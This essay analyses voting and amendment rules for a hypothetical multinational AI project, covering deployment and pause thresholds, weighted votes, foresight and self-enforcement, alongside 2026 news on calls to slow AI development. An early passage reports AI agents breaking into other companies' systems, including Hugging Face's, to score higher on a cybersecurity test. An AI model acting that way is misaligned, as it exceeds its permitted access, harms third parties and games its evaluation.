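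In September 2026 the American government acted much as the usual assumption predicts. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay asking AI companies to slow down. The next day President Trump said the United States was ahead of China, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026) reports that Trump worried about giving up that lead and said winning would help address the risks. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes an open split between the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, who backed a coordinated slowdown, and Trump, who wanted minimal regulation to keep America dominant.

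Still, Trump said he was worried about losing a lead, and a government with a bigger lead might worry less. Anthropic makes a similar argument in a paper on AI leadership in 2028, where it hopes that democracies can secure "a commanding lead by 2028" and so avoid a neck-and-neck race with the Chinese Communist Party. A member's harm ratio might therefore fall if its lead is narrow and rise if its lead is comfortable. Founders would then need to know both which member was ahead and by how much.

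The leading companies became more cautious during 2026 and gave reasons from their own work. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training, and that developers might have to pace AI so society could adapt.

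Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, cites the same incident, along with AI's growing ability to build its own successors. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers from such weak models, but an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. By this reasoning, *r* depends on how capable the models are as well as on who leads. If all members accepted this reasoning, they might tighten D and P together, even under a unanimity rule.

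Amodei also expects that under coordinated pacing the leading companies would keep their commercial advantage and the United States would keep its lead. He wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips at the same time. His critics think his company is protecting its position. Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen (2026), in *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*, quote the French finance minister, Roland Lescure: "Making everyone behind them slow down so they can stay in first place". Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the companies' caution is fear and how much is self-interest, but the distinction matters little for a vote on thresholds, because both would raise a leader's *r*.

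Anthropic later delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks because it had decided that its security and alignment were not yet good enough for the next generation. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and Chinese models seldom trail them by more than 6–12 months.

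A company that pauses alone loses ground to its competitors, while a member of a joint project would not lose ground to its partners. Fudan University describes a proposal for laboratories in several countries to pause together, subject to verification, because a single laboratory that stopped would fall behind. Companies may therefore be more willing to vote for a pause that also binds the others than how long they would pause alone suggests.

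Many of those behind in AI development wanted to go faster. Loeve and colleagues report that the French company Mistral, which many Europeans regard as their best hope of a frontier model, accused established firms of seeking regulation that favours those firms. Germany's digital ministry called stopping AI development unrealistic, given Europe's need for digital sovereignty, and the head of the country's AI industry association said European firms first had to catch up. Two months later, on 13 November, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told European Union leaders that Europe needed speed, money and strong coordination, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网 in *中美搁那争呢，咱欧洲也得入局* (2026).

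China, too, was behind and rejected the call. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson called the American debate fear-mongering, and that many in China saw the proposed slowdown as an attempt to preserve the American lead. In the Plan A scenario, an enforced tie helps to win China over, but Amodei's proposal offered no such tie because it came with continued limits on chips. ABC News quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, who asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States restricted China's computing power at the same time. A laggard's view of a pause may thus depend on whether the pause would let it catch up or keep it behind.

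Trump, Chinese state media and European governments all dismissed the idea of an AI slowdown within days (Hsiao 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Because the leading country and those behind it all rejected the idea, though for different reasons, the episode is weak evidence that being ahead lowers *r*. A proper test would look at whether a government changes its position after gaining or losing the lead, but the ranking of these governments did not change in those months. They also were not voting on a jointly owned model. Lescure's objection to a slowdown would carry less weight in a project whose members all got the same model on the same day. Although the leading companies became more cautious, governments would cast the votes in such a project.

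The September reactions do suggest that founders should worry about laggards at least as much as about the leader. Suppose one member pulls ahead and stays at *r* = 3, while the other nine become impatient to catch up and fall to *r* = 2. With A = 6 or A = 8, the nine can lower D to 7 and raise P to 4 over the leader's objection. With A = 10, the leader can block both changes even though it is the only member opposed.

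## Votes weighted by investment or capability

When votes are equal, impatient partners can outvote the leader. If votes are weighted by what each member invests or can build, the leader may be able to block those partners or even overrule them. A capability shift can then change the result of an amendment vote even if no member changes its position.

### Weighted rules and minimal winning coalitions

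Under a weighted majority rule, each member has a number of votes, called its weight, and a proposal passes if its supporters' weights add up to at least the threshold. A minimal winning coalition is a group that has enough votes to pass a proposal but would fall short if any member left. In the ten-member project with D = 8, for example, every group of eight members is a minimal winning coalition for a release.

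A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. If three members hold 49%, 49% and 2% of the votes and a proposal needs 51%, any two of them can pass it and none can pass it alone, just as if they had one vote each. *Cooperative Game Theory* (2025), a set of university lecture notes, gives a simpler case in which two members with three votes each and a threshold of five are in the same position as two members with one vote each and a threshold of two. A change in the weights therefore affects members' power only if it changes which groups can pass a proposal.

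### Why so few weighted rules are self-stable

Azrieli and Kim (2016), in *On the self-(in)stability of weighted majority rules*, applied Barberà and Jackson's test to weighted rules and found that only a few, all of a very particular form, pass it. Yotam Gafni's *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* arrives at the same class of rules from different assumptions. No minimal winning coalition in this class has more than two members, which leaves three possibilities:

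- One member decides everything.
- Three members decide by majority among themselves, and the rest have no say.
- One member has a veto and needs one partner, which can be any member on a fixed list.

Most other rules fail because a winning group can take votes away from everyone else. Suppose that nine members decide by simple majority, use the same rule for amendments, and are each equally likely to favour or oppose any proposal, independently of the others. Each member then gets its way 63.7% of the time. Five members can vote to strip the other four of their votes, which raises the figure for each of the five to 68.8% and lowers it to 50% for the other four. Three of the five can then exclude the other two and raise their own figure to 75%.

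The process stops at three because an amendment needs two votes, and no new rule can make two of the three members both better off. Any two of them already get their way whenever they agree, and when they disagree, exactly one of them gets its way under any rule. In Barberà and Jackson's model, the process never starts, because amendments can change only the threshold and not the distribution of votes.

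Majority rule among three is also fragile, since in Azrieli and Kim's model it is self-stable at only one value of a parameter in the members' utility function. The harm ratio *r* can also make it unstable. If *r* is above 1 and the members are otherwise alike, two of the three would both gain from requiring both of them to approve a release, because the third could no longer help one of them release a model that the other opposes. If *r* is below 1, they would both gain from letting either of them release a model alone. A project whose members fear bad releases more than needless halts could therefore end up with two voting members, each with a veto.

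### Beliefs, ties and the wish for power

Gafni assumes that all members share a belief about how likely each pattern of yes and no votes is, and then varies how demanding the test of stability is. A rule might have to survive under just one shared belief or under all of them. Members who are indifferent between two rules might always vote to keep the current one, or they might vote either way. For weighted rules, the results differ enormously:

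| A rule must survive under | Indifferent members keep the current rule | Indifferent members may vote either way |
|---|---|---|
| At least one shared belief | Every weighted rule passes | Every weighted rule passes |
| Every shared belief | Only rules whose minimal winning coalitions have one or two members pass | No weighted rule passes |

The top row admits so many rules because members might expect one decision to matter far more than any other and know how each of them will vote on it. Those who expect to lose that decision want a different rule, but they don't have the votes to change the rule either. So the finding that few weighted rules are self-stable means that few are stable whatever the members come to believe. Many more could last in a project whose members' beliefs suited the rule, at least until a capability shift changed those beliefs.

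Gafni's harshest-sounding result is that only dictatorship is self-stable when members have independent, fifty-fifty views and may vote either way if indifferent. This covers all rules under which extra support never hurts a proposal and a unanimous group gets its way. The result depends heavily on how indifferent members vote. Under majority rule among three, each member gets its way 75% of the time. If two members adopt a rule that passes a proposal whenever either supports it, both stay at 75% and the third drops to 50%. The two have no reason to make this change, but the assumption allows them to vote for it because they are indifferent.

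If a voting rule can be replaced only by another weighted rule, dictatorship is no longer the only self-stable rule. In Gafni's counterexample, one large member needs the support of any one other member to pass a proposal. In a group of ten, for example, the large member could hold ten of 19 votes and the others one each, with a threshold of 11. The large member would then get its way 99.9% of the time, and each of the others 50.1%. The only weighted rule the large member would prefer is dictatorship, but that would reduce the others to 50%, so none of them would vote for it. The rule is therefore self-stable, although it gives the other members very little power.

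Beliefs about future votes play no part in Hermida-Rivera (2025), in *Minimal Stable Voting Rules*, where members simply want as much power as they can get. The model sets four conditions on what they want:

- No rule is at least as good as another for every member and better for some.
- Only a member's position in the rule matters, not its name.
- A member with no influence doesn't care which rule leaves it powerless.
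- Some influence is always better than none.

A rule is minimal stable if no alternative would leave every member of some minimal winning coalition at least as well off and at least one of them better off. This is stricter than a definition that only rules out alternatives under which every supporter gains. Hermida-Rivera uses the stricter definition because the supporters who gain could compensate the indifferent ones with money or concessions.

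Any rule with a single minimal winning coalition, such as unanimity, is minimal stable, and every minimal stable rule gives at least one member a veto. Unanimity among nine members therefore passes Hermida-Rivera's test, although it fails Gafni's strictest tests. For a constitution, Hermida-Rivera also requires the amendment rule to survive a vote on itself, and shows that a constitution can pass only if some member can veto amendments. A constitution that uses simple majority for ordinary decisions is therefore stable if amendments require unanimity, but not if they require two-thirds.

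Many real constitutions with a two-thirds amendment rule have nevertheless kept their voting rules for decades. Hermida-Rivera attributes this to political parties having evolved in ways that make such constitutions stable. Lasting alliances between governments might also keep an AI project's voting rules stable, but that is a guess.

All three papers depend most on the assumption that an amendment can redistribute votes in any way. Founders could remove this assumption by requiring unanimity to change the distribution of votes while leaving D and P open to amendment. Barberà and Jackson's milder results would then apply to D and P, as long as the votes stayed equal. A high amendment threshold short of unanimity can fail to protect members. In the nine-member example, seven could still exclude the other two and raise their own figure from 63.7% to 65.6%, so preventing this would require A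 = 8.

Some deployment thresholds are unsafe even when amendments need unanimity. Suppose a release needs 80% of the votes and three blocs each hold more than 20%. If members expect the blocs to take turns objecting, every release fails and each bloc gets its way one time in three. If a release needed the support of only two blocs, each bloc would get its way two times in three, so every member would vote for that change. One of Gafni's propositions implies that this can happen at any threshold above two-thirds. It can't happen at two-thirds itself, because three blocs cannot each hold more than a third of the votes.

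In Gafni's model, members mind an unwanted release no more than an unwanted delay. The result could change if they minded the release *r* times as much, where *r* is the harm ratio. In each round, blocking the release disappoints two blocs, while allowing it harms one. The members would therefore lower the threshold only if *r* were below 2. At *r* = 3, they would keep it at 80%.

### The United States' share in the Forethought draft

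Forethought's draft treaty distributes votes in proportion to equity, and founding members invest in proportion to the equity they receive. The United States would get 52%, and eight other suggested founders (the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would together get 15%. Another 10% is for countries in good standing, which have agreed not to train frontier models. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries would get votes.

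Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. They include deploying a model, releasing its weights, turning away a willing applicant and amending the treaty, so D and A are the same.

The draft does not specify which shares count towards the total, but that determines whether the United States could meet the two-thirds threshold by itself:

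| Shares that count | United States | Other founders | Everyone else | Can the United States amend alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equity | 52% | 15% | 33% | No |
| All except the 23%, which companies have bought | 67.5% | 19.5% | 13% | Yes |
| Founders' shares only | 77.6% | 22.4% | 0% | Yes |

The calculation is 52 divided by 77 in the middle row and 52 divided by 67 in the last. In both cases the United States could deploy a model and amend the treaty without any partner. The rule would then be a dictatorship in the formal sense, and it would be self-stable under most of the definitions above because the one member able to change it would have no reason to.

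If other countries buy *c* of the 23 percentage points and companies buy the rest, the American share of the vote falls in between. If countries in good standing vote, the share is 52/(77 + *c*), which is at least two-thirds when *c* is no more than 1. If countries in good standing don't vote, it is 52/(67 + *c*), which is at least two-thirds when *c* is no more than 11. The draft suggests that they would not vote, because it lists influence over decisions as a benefit for member countries only.

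The timing of the sales makes this more serious. Unsold shares presumably carry no votes, so the United States would start with 67.5% or 77.6% of the votes and fall below two-thirds only as other countries bought shares. Until then, it could amend the treaty to protect its position. It could also reject applicants whose purchases would dilute its share, because admission is one of the major decisions.

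Forethought intends the two-thirds threshold to meaningfully constrain American power over the most important decisions. It would do so if all equity counted and countries bought the 23%. The United States would then hold 52% and need another 14.7 percentage points to pass an amendment. The other eight founders together could supply 15, so if nobody else supported the amendment, almost any one of them could block it. The United States would still have a veto, because everyone else would hold only 48%.

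Pausing is not on the draft's list of major decisions, so it would presumably need a simple majority. The United States could then halt a training run alone, but the other members could not, even together. A responsible scaling policy, agreed by a two-thirds majority, might soften this by specifying in advance when training must stop. Kill switches in data centres might also soften it. Forethought wants the leaders of every founding member to be able to use them, in case the United States tries to take over the project. If any founder could use them alone, P would in effect be 1, and that founder could keep shutting down a model that all the others wanted to use.

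The draft treaty is meant to be temporary. Its members would have to agree on definitive arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat, the satellite organisation that Forethought took as its model, also changed its members' voting shares after an interim period. The draft does not specify which rules would apply if the members failed to agree. If the interim rules stayed in force, the United States would lose little by waiting.

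### Requiring two-thirds of the founders as well

The summary of Forethought's proposal requires major decisions to have the support of two-thirds of the founding members as well as two-thirds of the votes, a rule known as a double majority. The draft treaty omits this safeguard. With nine founders, six would have to agree, so the United States would need the support of five of the other eight even if it held 77.6% of the votes.

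This test would prevent the United States from deploying a model or amending the treaty alone. Any four of the other founders could block either move, although four of average size would hold only 7.5% of the equity. But the United States would keep its veto, because the other eight founders could meet the required number of founders and still fall far short of two-thirds of the votes.

When only founders vote, the two tests together are equivalent to a single weighted rule in which the United States has four votes, each other founder has one, and a proposal needs nine of the 12. The United States and five partners have exactly nine votes, while the eight others have eight. The second test therefore reduces an effective dictatorship to a third of the votes and a veto. (Hermida-Rivera observes that rules with two chambers usually can't be rewritten as a single weighted rule, so this case is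 unusual.)

The double majority gives the United States a veto, so it meets Hermida-Rivera's necessary condition, but meeting that condition does not guarantee that it is minimal stable. Its minimal winning coalitions have six members, so it would not survive under every belief in Gafni's model. Amendments to the United Nations Charter similarly need two-thirds of the member states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council.

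The second test works as a safeguard only if it also applies to amendments. Forethought's summary gives alignment targets, weight releases and deployment as examples of major decisions, but only the draft treaty includes amendments. If founders adopted the test for deployment alone, the United States could use its two-thirds of the votes to abolish the test and then deploy the model. California's voters changed their school-bond rule in much the same way.

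Forethought also proposes a technical version of the test. The project would encrypt each model's weights, divide them among the founders, and make them usable only if two-thirds of the founders agreed. If this proved feasible, the founders could not release a model just by amending the written rules.

### How four kinds of weights respond to a capability shift

In a hypothetical project with ten members, amendments need two-thirds of the votes. The leader starts with 28% of the investment and each of the other nine with 8%. As AI becomes more valuable, the leader invests faster than its partners, and its share rises to 64% and then to 73%. The table shows how many partners the leader needs to pass an amendment at each share, and whether it has a veto.

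| How votes are set | Leader invests 28% | Leader invests 64% | Leader invests 73% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the original shares | 5 partners, no veto | 5 partners, no veto | 5 partners, no veto |
| In proportion to investment | 5 partners, no veto | 1 partner, veto | No partners, veto |
| In proportion to investment, up to a cap of 35% | 5 partners, no veto | 5 partners, veto | 5 partners, veto |
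| In proportion to investment, plus the consent of seven of the ten members | 6 partners, no veto | 6 partners, veto | 6 partners, veto |

Fixed weights protect the thresholds from a change in votes, but the nine others can still amend the rules over the leader's objection if they all agree, however much it has invested. A leader in that position has the strongest reason to try to leave the project.

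Votes in proportion to investment avoid this problem, but the thresholds can stop restraining the leader without any amendment to the rules. Once the leader holds two-thirds of the votes, it can meet a two-thirds threshold alone. The partners could see this coming but may be too late to stop it, because the leader can veto any new limit on its votes once its share passes one-third.

A cap must therefore be in the rules before the shift, and it then has a good chance of lasting. When the leader invests 73%, a cap of 35% leaves each partner with 7.2% of the votes, compared with 3% without one. The leader would need five partners to remove the cap, and each would give up more than half its votes, so the leader would have to offer them something valuable in return or threaten them with something worse.

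The level of the cap determines whether the leader has a veto. With a two-thirds threshold, a leader capped at 35% can block any amendment, while one capped at 30% cannot. The table assumes that the partners receive the leader's votes above the cap. If the project ignored those votes instead, a leader with 73% of the investment would have 35 votes out of 62, or 56%, and would need three partners instead of five. Forethought's draft has the same weakness, because leaving out the companies' shares increases the weight of everyone else's.

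A double majority is the most reliable way to keep the leader dependent on its partners, because investing more doesn't change the number of members. But it also lets any four members block an amendment indefinitely, including one that would correct a mistake. And if new members count towards the seven, a leader could recruit small allies to outnumber its critics. Forethought avoids this by counting only the founders.

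Investment is an imperfect measure of capability. A member whose engineers find a better training method may take the lead without investing more, and so without gaining votes. Members could instead base votes on a direct measure of capability, such as the chips a member controls or the performance of the models it can train. But they would have to agree on the measure and verify it, and each would gain votes by pulling ahead of the others, which would reward the kind of race that a joint project is supposed to prevent.

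## Members that foresee the next amendment

In Barberà and Jackson's model, voters compare two rules as if the winner would be permanent, even though the theory is about rules that may be replaced. A member with more foresight would consider what the group will do next under the new rule. Such a member might prefer a slightly lower deployment threshold but vote against it because adopting it would make a further cut easier to pass. A threshold can then stay in place even when the members who prefer a different one have enough votes to change it.

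### A club that votes on its own size

*Dynamic voting in clubs* (Roberts, 2015), which first appeared in 1999, examines an organisation whose members choose its size. Potential members stand in a fixed queue, and a club of size *x* consists of the first *x* people in it. In each period, the current members choose the next period's size by majority vote, and the members of the new club then do the same. People further back in the queue have a stronger preference for a large club, much as a more easterly country might care more about the European Union expanding to the east. A payoff one period later is worth δ times as much as the same payoff now, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1.

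In equilibrium, the members expect the club to follow a path, and no other choice would beat the next step on that path in a majority vote. Roberts proves that such an equilibrium exists and that each step is the one the median member wants, given what will follow. The club either grows or shrinks, without reversing direction, and stops changing after a finite number of periods.

The club may stop because it has reached the median member's favourite size, which Roberts calls an extrinsic steady state. It may also stop at an intrinsic steady state, where the median member would like a different size but dislikes what would come after it. In one of Roberts's examples, the median member would like the club to be one member smaller, but the smaller club would then shrink by two more. The member's loss in each period is the square of the distance from its favourite size. Staying put therefore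 costs 1 in every period, while shrinking costs nothing for one period and 4 in every period after that. The median member votes to stay if

1/(1 − δ) ≤ 4δ/(1 − δ), which means that δ ≥ 1/4

A less patient member would take the one good period. If δ is small enough, no intrinsic steady states exist at all.

### From eight to seven to six

Changing D doesn't change who votes in the ten-member project, so a member that fears a chain of amendments needs some other reason to expect one. Suppose each of the ten members is equally likely to favour or oppose any given release, but their harm ratios differ. Seven have *r* = 1.3 and like D = 6 best. Two have *r* = 3 and like D = 8 best. The tenth, the middle member, has *r* = 2 and likes D = 7 best, but prefers 8 to 6. Any amendment to D also changes P to keep D + P at eleven.

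Eight members would rather have 7 than 8. Whether they vote for it depends on the amendment threshold:

| Amendment threshold | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed at 6 or 7 | D falls to 6 | The seven can go straight to 6 without the middle member |
| A fixed at 8 | D falls to 7 | The middle member supplies the eighth vote, and the seven can't go further alone |
| A fixed at 9 or 10 | D stays at 8 | Only eight members want any change |
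| A always equal to D | D stays at 8 | At 7 the seven could go on to 6, so the middle member votes no |

Fear of the next amendment preserves D = 8 only in the last row. A member that prefers 6 to 7 in this example also prefers 6 to 8. If A is fixed and there are enough such members to lower D from 7 to 6, there are also enough to lower it directly from 8 to 6. If there are too few, D would stay at 7, and the middle member has no further amendment to fear. The first amendment creates a risk of a second when it makes the second easier to pass, as it does when the same threshold governs both releases and amendments. In Forethought's draft treaty, for example, lowering the two-thirds threshold for major decisions would also lower the threshold for the next amendment.

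The middle member's reasoning also depends on exactly seven members wanting 6. If eight did, they could lower D from 8 to 6 by themselves. If only six did, and two members liked 7 best, those eight could safely lower D to 7, because the six would then be one vote short of lowering it to 6.

Whether the middle member keeps D = 8 also depends on how patient it is. If its payoff at D = 8 is set to 0, its payoff in suitable units is 12 at D = 7 and −30 at D = 6. It keeps D = 8 if 12 ≤ 30δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 2/7. A member that discounts the future by 10% a year would meet this condition unless amendments were at least twelve years apart.

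The eight members could avoid this problem by lowering D to 7 and fixing A at 8 in the same vote, provided that later changes to A also needed eight votes. The middle member would then get its favourite threshold without risking a further drop to 6. Founders that count on fear of a chain to protect D = 8 should expect someone to propose this compromise.

Admitting new members can start a chain even if A is fixed, because it changes who votes next. Roberts shows this with clubs whose members split the cost of something they can all use. Each new member reduces everyone's share, so the median member always wants the club to grow. Such a club may stop growing only when the median member dislikes where the next enlargement would lead. A joint AI project that admitted countries to spread the cost of training could face the same problem.

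### One more link in the chain

In *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin turned this kind of reasoning into a general method. In their model, players choose among a finite list of arrangements, each with its own set of winning coalitions. In each period players propose replacements and vote on them, and a replacement takes effect if its supporters form a winning coalition under the current arrangement.

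If the players are patient and their preferences contain no cycles, one can find the stable arrangements by working backwards. An arrangement is stable if no winning coalition prefers another stable arrangement to it. In one of the paper's examples, an elite prefers a constitutional monarchy to an absolute one but keeps the absolute monarchy because a constitutional one would lead to democracy.

When A equals D in the ten-member example, 6 is stable, 7 is not, and 8 is therefore stable. Now suppose that six of the seven members with *r* = 1.3 fall to 0.9, so that they mind a needless halt slightly more than a bad release and like D = 5 best:

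- At 5, only four members want a higher threshold, so 5 is stable.
- At 6, the six have enough votes to move to 5, so 6 is not stable.
- At 7, a move to 6 needs the vote of the member still at *r* = 1.3. It likes 6 best but prefers 7 to 5, so it refuses, and 7 is stable.
- At 8, the middle member can now vote for 7 without fear, so 8 is not stable.

Six members have become less cautious, and the middle member is now more willing to lower the threshold because the threat of 5 now keeps D at 7. A forecast that stopped one amendment earlier would be wrong.

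### Weighted rules that foresight rescues

*Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* applies a similar test to weighted votes. Members of a winning coalition start down a path of amendments only if each of them strictly prefers the rule at the end of it to the current one. A rule passes if it belongs to every set of outcomes that is consistent with this reasoning. Gafni ran the test by computer for small groups whose members have independent, fifty-fifty views:

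| Members | Weighted rules | Self-stable without foresight | Added by foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| 5 | 1,683 | 80 | 86 |

With four members, all ten rescued rules give members unequal power. In one type, a single member has a veto and needs two of the other three to pass a proposal. In the other, two strong members can pass a proposal together, and either can pass one with both weak members.

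With five members, one of the 86 rescued rules must give everyone an equal vote. Swapping the members' roles in an unequal rule produces a family of rules whose size is a multiple of five, and 86 is not a multiple of five. The equal rule can't be simple majority, because three members would take over and decide by majority among themselves. It can't be unanimity either, because all five members would gain from switching to one of the other rescued rules. The equal rule must therefore require four votes out of five, the same 80% as D = 8 in a project of ten.

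Under the four-of-five rule, each member gets its way 62.5% of the time. Four of them could exclude the fifth and decide by three votes out of four, which would raise each one's share to 68.8%. But three of those four could then exclude the fourth and reach 75%, leaving the fourth with 50%. If the fourth member foresees this, it votes against the first exclusion, which then fails with only three of the four votes it needs.

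This protection depends on the fourth member knowing that it will be next. If each of the four thinks it is as likely as the others to be left out, its expected figure is three-quarters of 75% plus one-quarter of 50%, or 68.8%, and all four would accept the gamble.

Foresight also makes self-stable a rule that serves the group better than any rule that is self-stable without foresight. Under this rule, one member has two votes, the other four have one each, and a proposal needs four of the six votes. The member with two votes gets its way 81.3% of the time, and each of the others 62.5%. Simple majority among the five would give a higher total across members, but it isn't self-stable even with foresight. Gafni has no general result for larger groups, so it is unknown whether an eight-of-ten rule would be self-stable with foresight.

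### Capability shifts that members expect

The members discussed so far foresee amendments but not changes in who leads. Roberts points out that an unexpected shock can break an intrinsic steady state. The club then moves in the direction its median member already wanted and does not return. A surprise capability shift could do the same to a deployment threshold that lasted only because members feared the next amendment. Roberts leaves open what happens if members foresee the shock.

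In the model in Lagunoff's (2008) *Dynamic Stability and Reform of Political Institutions*, a society uses its current voting rule in each period to choose both a policy and the rule for the next period. Economic conditions may then change. Lagunoff treats each rule as a player whose preferences are given by the measure of welfare that its choices maximise. Under majority rule, these are usually the median voter's preferences. A rule is stable if the society, using that rule, chooses it again for the next period.

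A voting rule is forward consistent if the rule it chooses today for tomorrow would still look best if the society waited until tomorrow to choose. It is backward consistent if the choice it would make tomorrow already looks best today. In the main result, Lagunoff proves that every rule with both properties is stable and that every stable rule is forward consistent.

Votes weighted by wealth usually fail this test when the distribution of wealth changes. The rule stays the same, but a different voter becomes pivotal, meaning that their support decides the outcome. Today's pivotal voter can foresee this and changes the rule to limit their loss of power. Simple majority is safer because it depends on who is in the middle, and under standard assumptions about economic change, a richer person can expect to stay richer. In an AI project, one vote per member would have this advantage only if the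 members kept their order from most to least cautious. A shift that turned a cautious laggard into an eager leader could change who was in the middle.

Allocating votes in proportion to investment gives members a reason to act early. In the earlier example with a two-thirds amendment rule, the leader's nine partners can cap its votes only until its share passes one-third. Even when the leader has its starting share of 28%, all nine partners must agree, because eight have only 64% of the votes. The leader can therefore stop the cap by winning over one partner.

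The leader has the opposite incentive. It needs five partners to pass an amendment of its own now, but none once its share reaches 73%. It can avoid making concessions to partners by waiting, and it has good reason to call any discussion of a cap premature.

When votes are equal, some members would have to bind their future selves. Suppose A = 6, four members are eager and six are cautious, and two of the cautious members will pull ahead and become eager. If changes to A also need only six votes, the six cautious members can raise A to 7 today, which would leave the six members who are eager after the shift one vote short of lowering D. But this requires the votes of the two who will later regret it. They may agree if nobody knows which two will pull ahead, since each of the six is then more likely to stay cautious and need the protection than to become eager and resent it. If the two already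 know, they may refuse, and the other four don't have enough votes to raise A.

Acting early can also hurt members that pose little danger. *Political Economy in a Changing World* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2015) extends the theory to societies in which payoffs and political power change at random. It identifies conditions under which the risk that radicals will seize power leads to the repression of less radical groups. By analogy, cautious members that feared a reckless future leader might refuse votes to only moderately eager applicants, in case those applicants later helped the leader.

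### How far ahead governments look

These theories require difficult reasoning from voters. In the example where six members like D = 5 best, a middle member that doesn't look ahead votes for 7. If it looks one amendment ahead, it expects a further change to 6 and votes to keep 8. If it follows the chain to the end, it votes for 7 after all. It also has to judge how far ahead the others look. If the member with *r* = 1.3 is short-sighted, it will vote for 6 once D is 7, and the six will then lower D to 5. A cautious government might reasonably refuse any change under such uncertainty, which would keep D = 8 for a reason that none of the models includes.

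Governments may also care less about the future than the countries they represent do. The middle member keeps 8 only if δ is at least 2/7. If a minister cares only about results while in office and has a one-in-four chance of still being there at the next review, their δ is no more than 1/4. Because this is below 2/7, the minister would take the lower threshold now and leave the next amendment to a successor.

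According to Lagunoff, the Citizens' Council of Venice gradually lowered its voting threshold from unanimity to a simple majority between 1032 and 1300. A cautious member of an AI project would fear this kind of gradual change. While the council still required unanimity, a single member who foresaw the later steps and disliked them could have blocked the first one. Either nobody looked that far ahead or nobody minded enough to object, which is plausible because the process continued long after the first voters had died. Lagunoff mentions Venice only as an example of reform, and the dates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

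In the models, rules also settle if conditions stay the same, but conditions rarely do. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2020), in *Institutional Change and Institutional Persistence*, argue that most institutions are in constant flux, although earlier choices still shape how they respond to shocks. If that is true of an AI project, its members would have to predict further capability shifts as well as one another's votes, and a threshold that depended on both predictions being right would be fragile.

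## Members that can leave or go it alone

An amendment rule binds only the members that stay in the project and obey the rule, and no court or police force could make a government do either. A government that lost a vote on a pause could keep training in secret, openly refuse to pause, or leave, as Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019. The thresholds therefore also have to make each member better off obeying them than going its own way.

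### Voting without outside enforcement

In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (2003, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2006), Maggi and Morelli work out which voting rules an organisation can sustain when nobody outside it enforces its decisions. In their model, *N* identical members vote in every period on a joint action, such as adopting a common standard. The action brings each member a benefit *B*, but only if all of them take part. Taking part costs a member either θ_L, which is less than *B*, or θ_H, which is more, so only members with the low cost want the action. Each knows only its own cost, so they vote to find out how many want to act, and then each decides whether to take part.

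If the members meet only once, those with the high cost will not take part, whatever the vote. Their best rule is to act only when everyone votes yes. This unanimity rule needs coordination but no enforcement, because it never requires a member to act against its own interest.

If they meet again and again, the others can punish a member that refuses to take part. They can stop cooperating altogether or, less drastically, expel it. A member that has lost the vote then complies if

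θ_H − *B* ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × *U*(*q*)

The left side is what the member saves by refusing once. On the right, *U*(*q*) is a member's expected payoff per period when the action needs *q* votes, and δ/(1 − δ) is the total weight on all later periods at the discount factor δ.

The temptation on the left is the same for every threshold short of unanimity, so the easiest of these to enforce is the one with the highest *U*(*q*). Members would also choose this threshold if a court enforced their votes. They can use it if they are patient enough. Otherwise they have to fall back on unanimity, because no threshold in between is easier to enforce.

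### Obeying a vote to pause

A pause fits this model fairly well, because a halt by nine members gives little protection if the tenth keeps training a dangerous model. Suppose that ten members have a harm ratio of 3. A halt is then worth 3 to each member that wants it and costs each of the others 1, and the best pause threshold is P = 3, as before. (Maggi and Morelli exclude thresholds below one half because of the risk of cycles, which D = 8 prevents here.) If each member independently wants a halt in one round out of five, the compliance condition gives these results:

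| Rule and members' views | Expected payoff per round | Smallest δ at which outvoted members obey |
|---|---|---|
| P = 3, independent views | 0.129 | 0.89 |
| P = 4, independent views | 0.089 | 0.92 |
| P = 3, all ten share the same view in half of the rounds | 0.364 | 0.73 |
| P = 10, independent views | Almost 0 | Any |

Raising P from 3 to 4 makes pauses harder to enforce, even though it seems to favor members that dislike them. An outvoted member is just as tempted to keep training, and the project is worth less to it. At P = 10 no member is ever outvoted, but all ten would agree to a halt only about once in ten million rounds.

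Maggi and Morelli prove that similar interests make it easier to sustain a majority rule, as the third row illustrates, even though like-minded members might be expected to manage well with unanimity. Members that usually agree gain more from cooperating, so they have more to lose by cheating. A capability shift that drives members' interests apart can therefore weaken obedience even if nobody proposes an amendment.

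The discount factor also depends on how often the members vote. For a member that values next year's payoffs at 80% of this year's, δ would be 0.8 if the members voted once a year and about 0.95 if they voted every three months. Under P = 3, that member would obey with quarterly votes but not with annual ones.

The temptation to defy a decision also depends on what is being decided. Maggi and Morelli show that an organisation may be able to use majority rule for technical matters while needing unanimity for sensitive ones, because a member has more to gain by defying a sensitive decision. The European Union's rules follow this pattern. Halting an AI training run that might secure a lasting lead is about as sensitive as a decision can be, so a low pause threshold is hardest to enforce when the members most need it.

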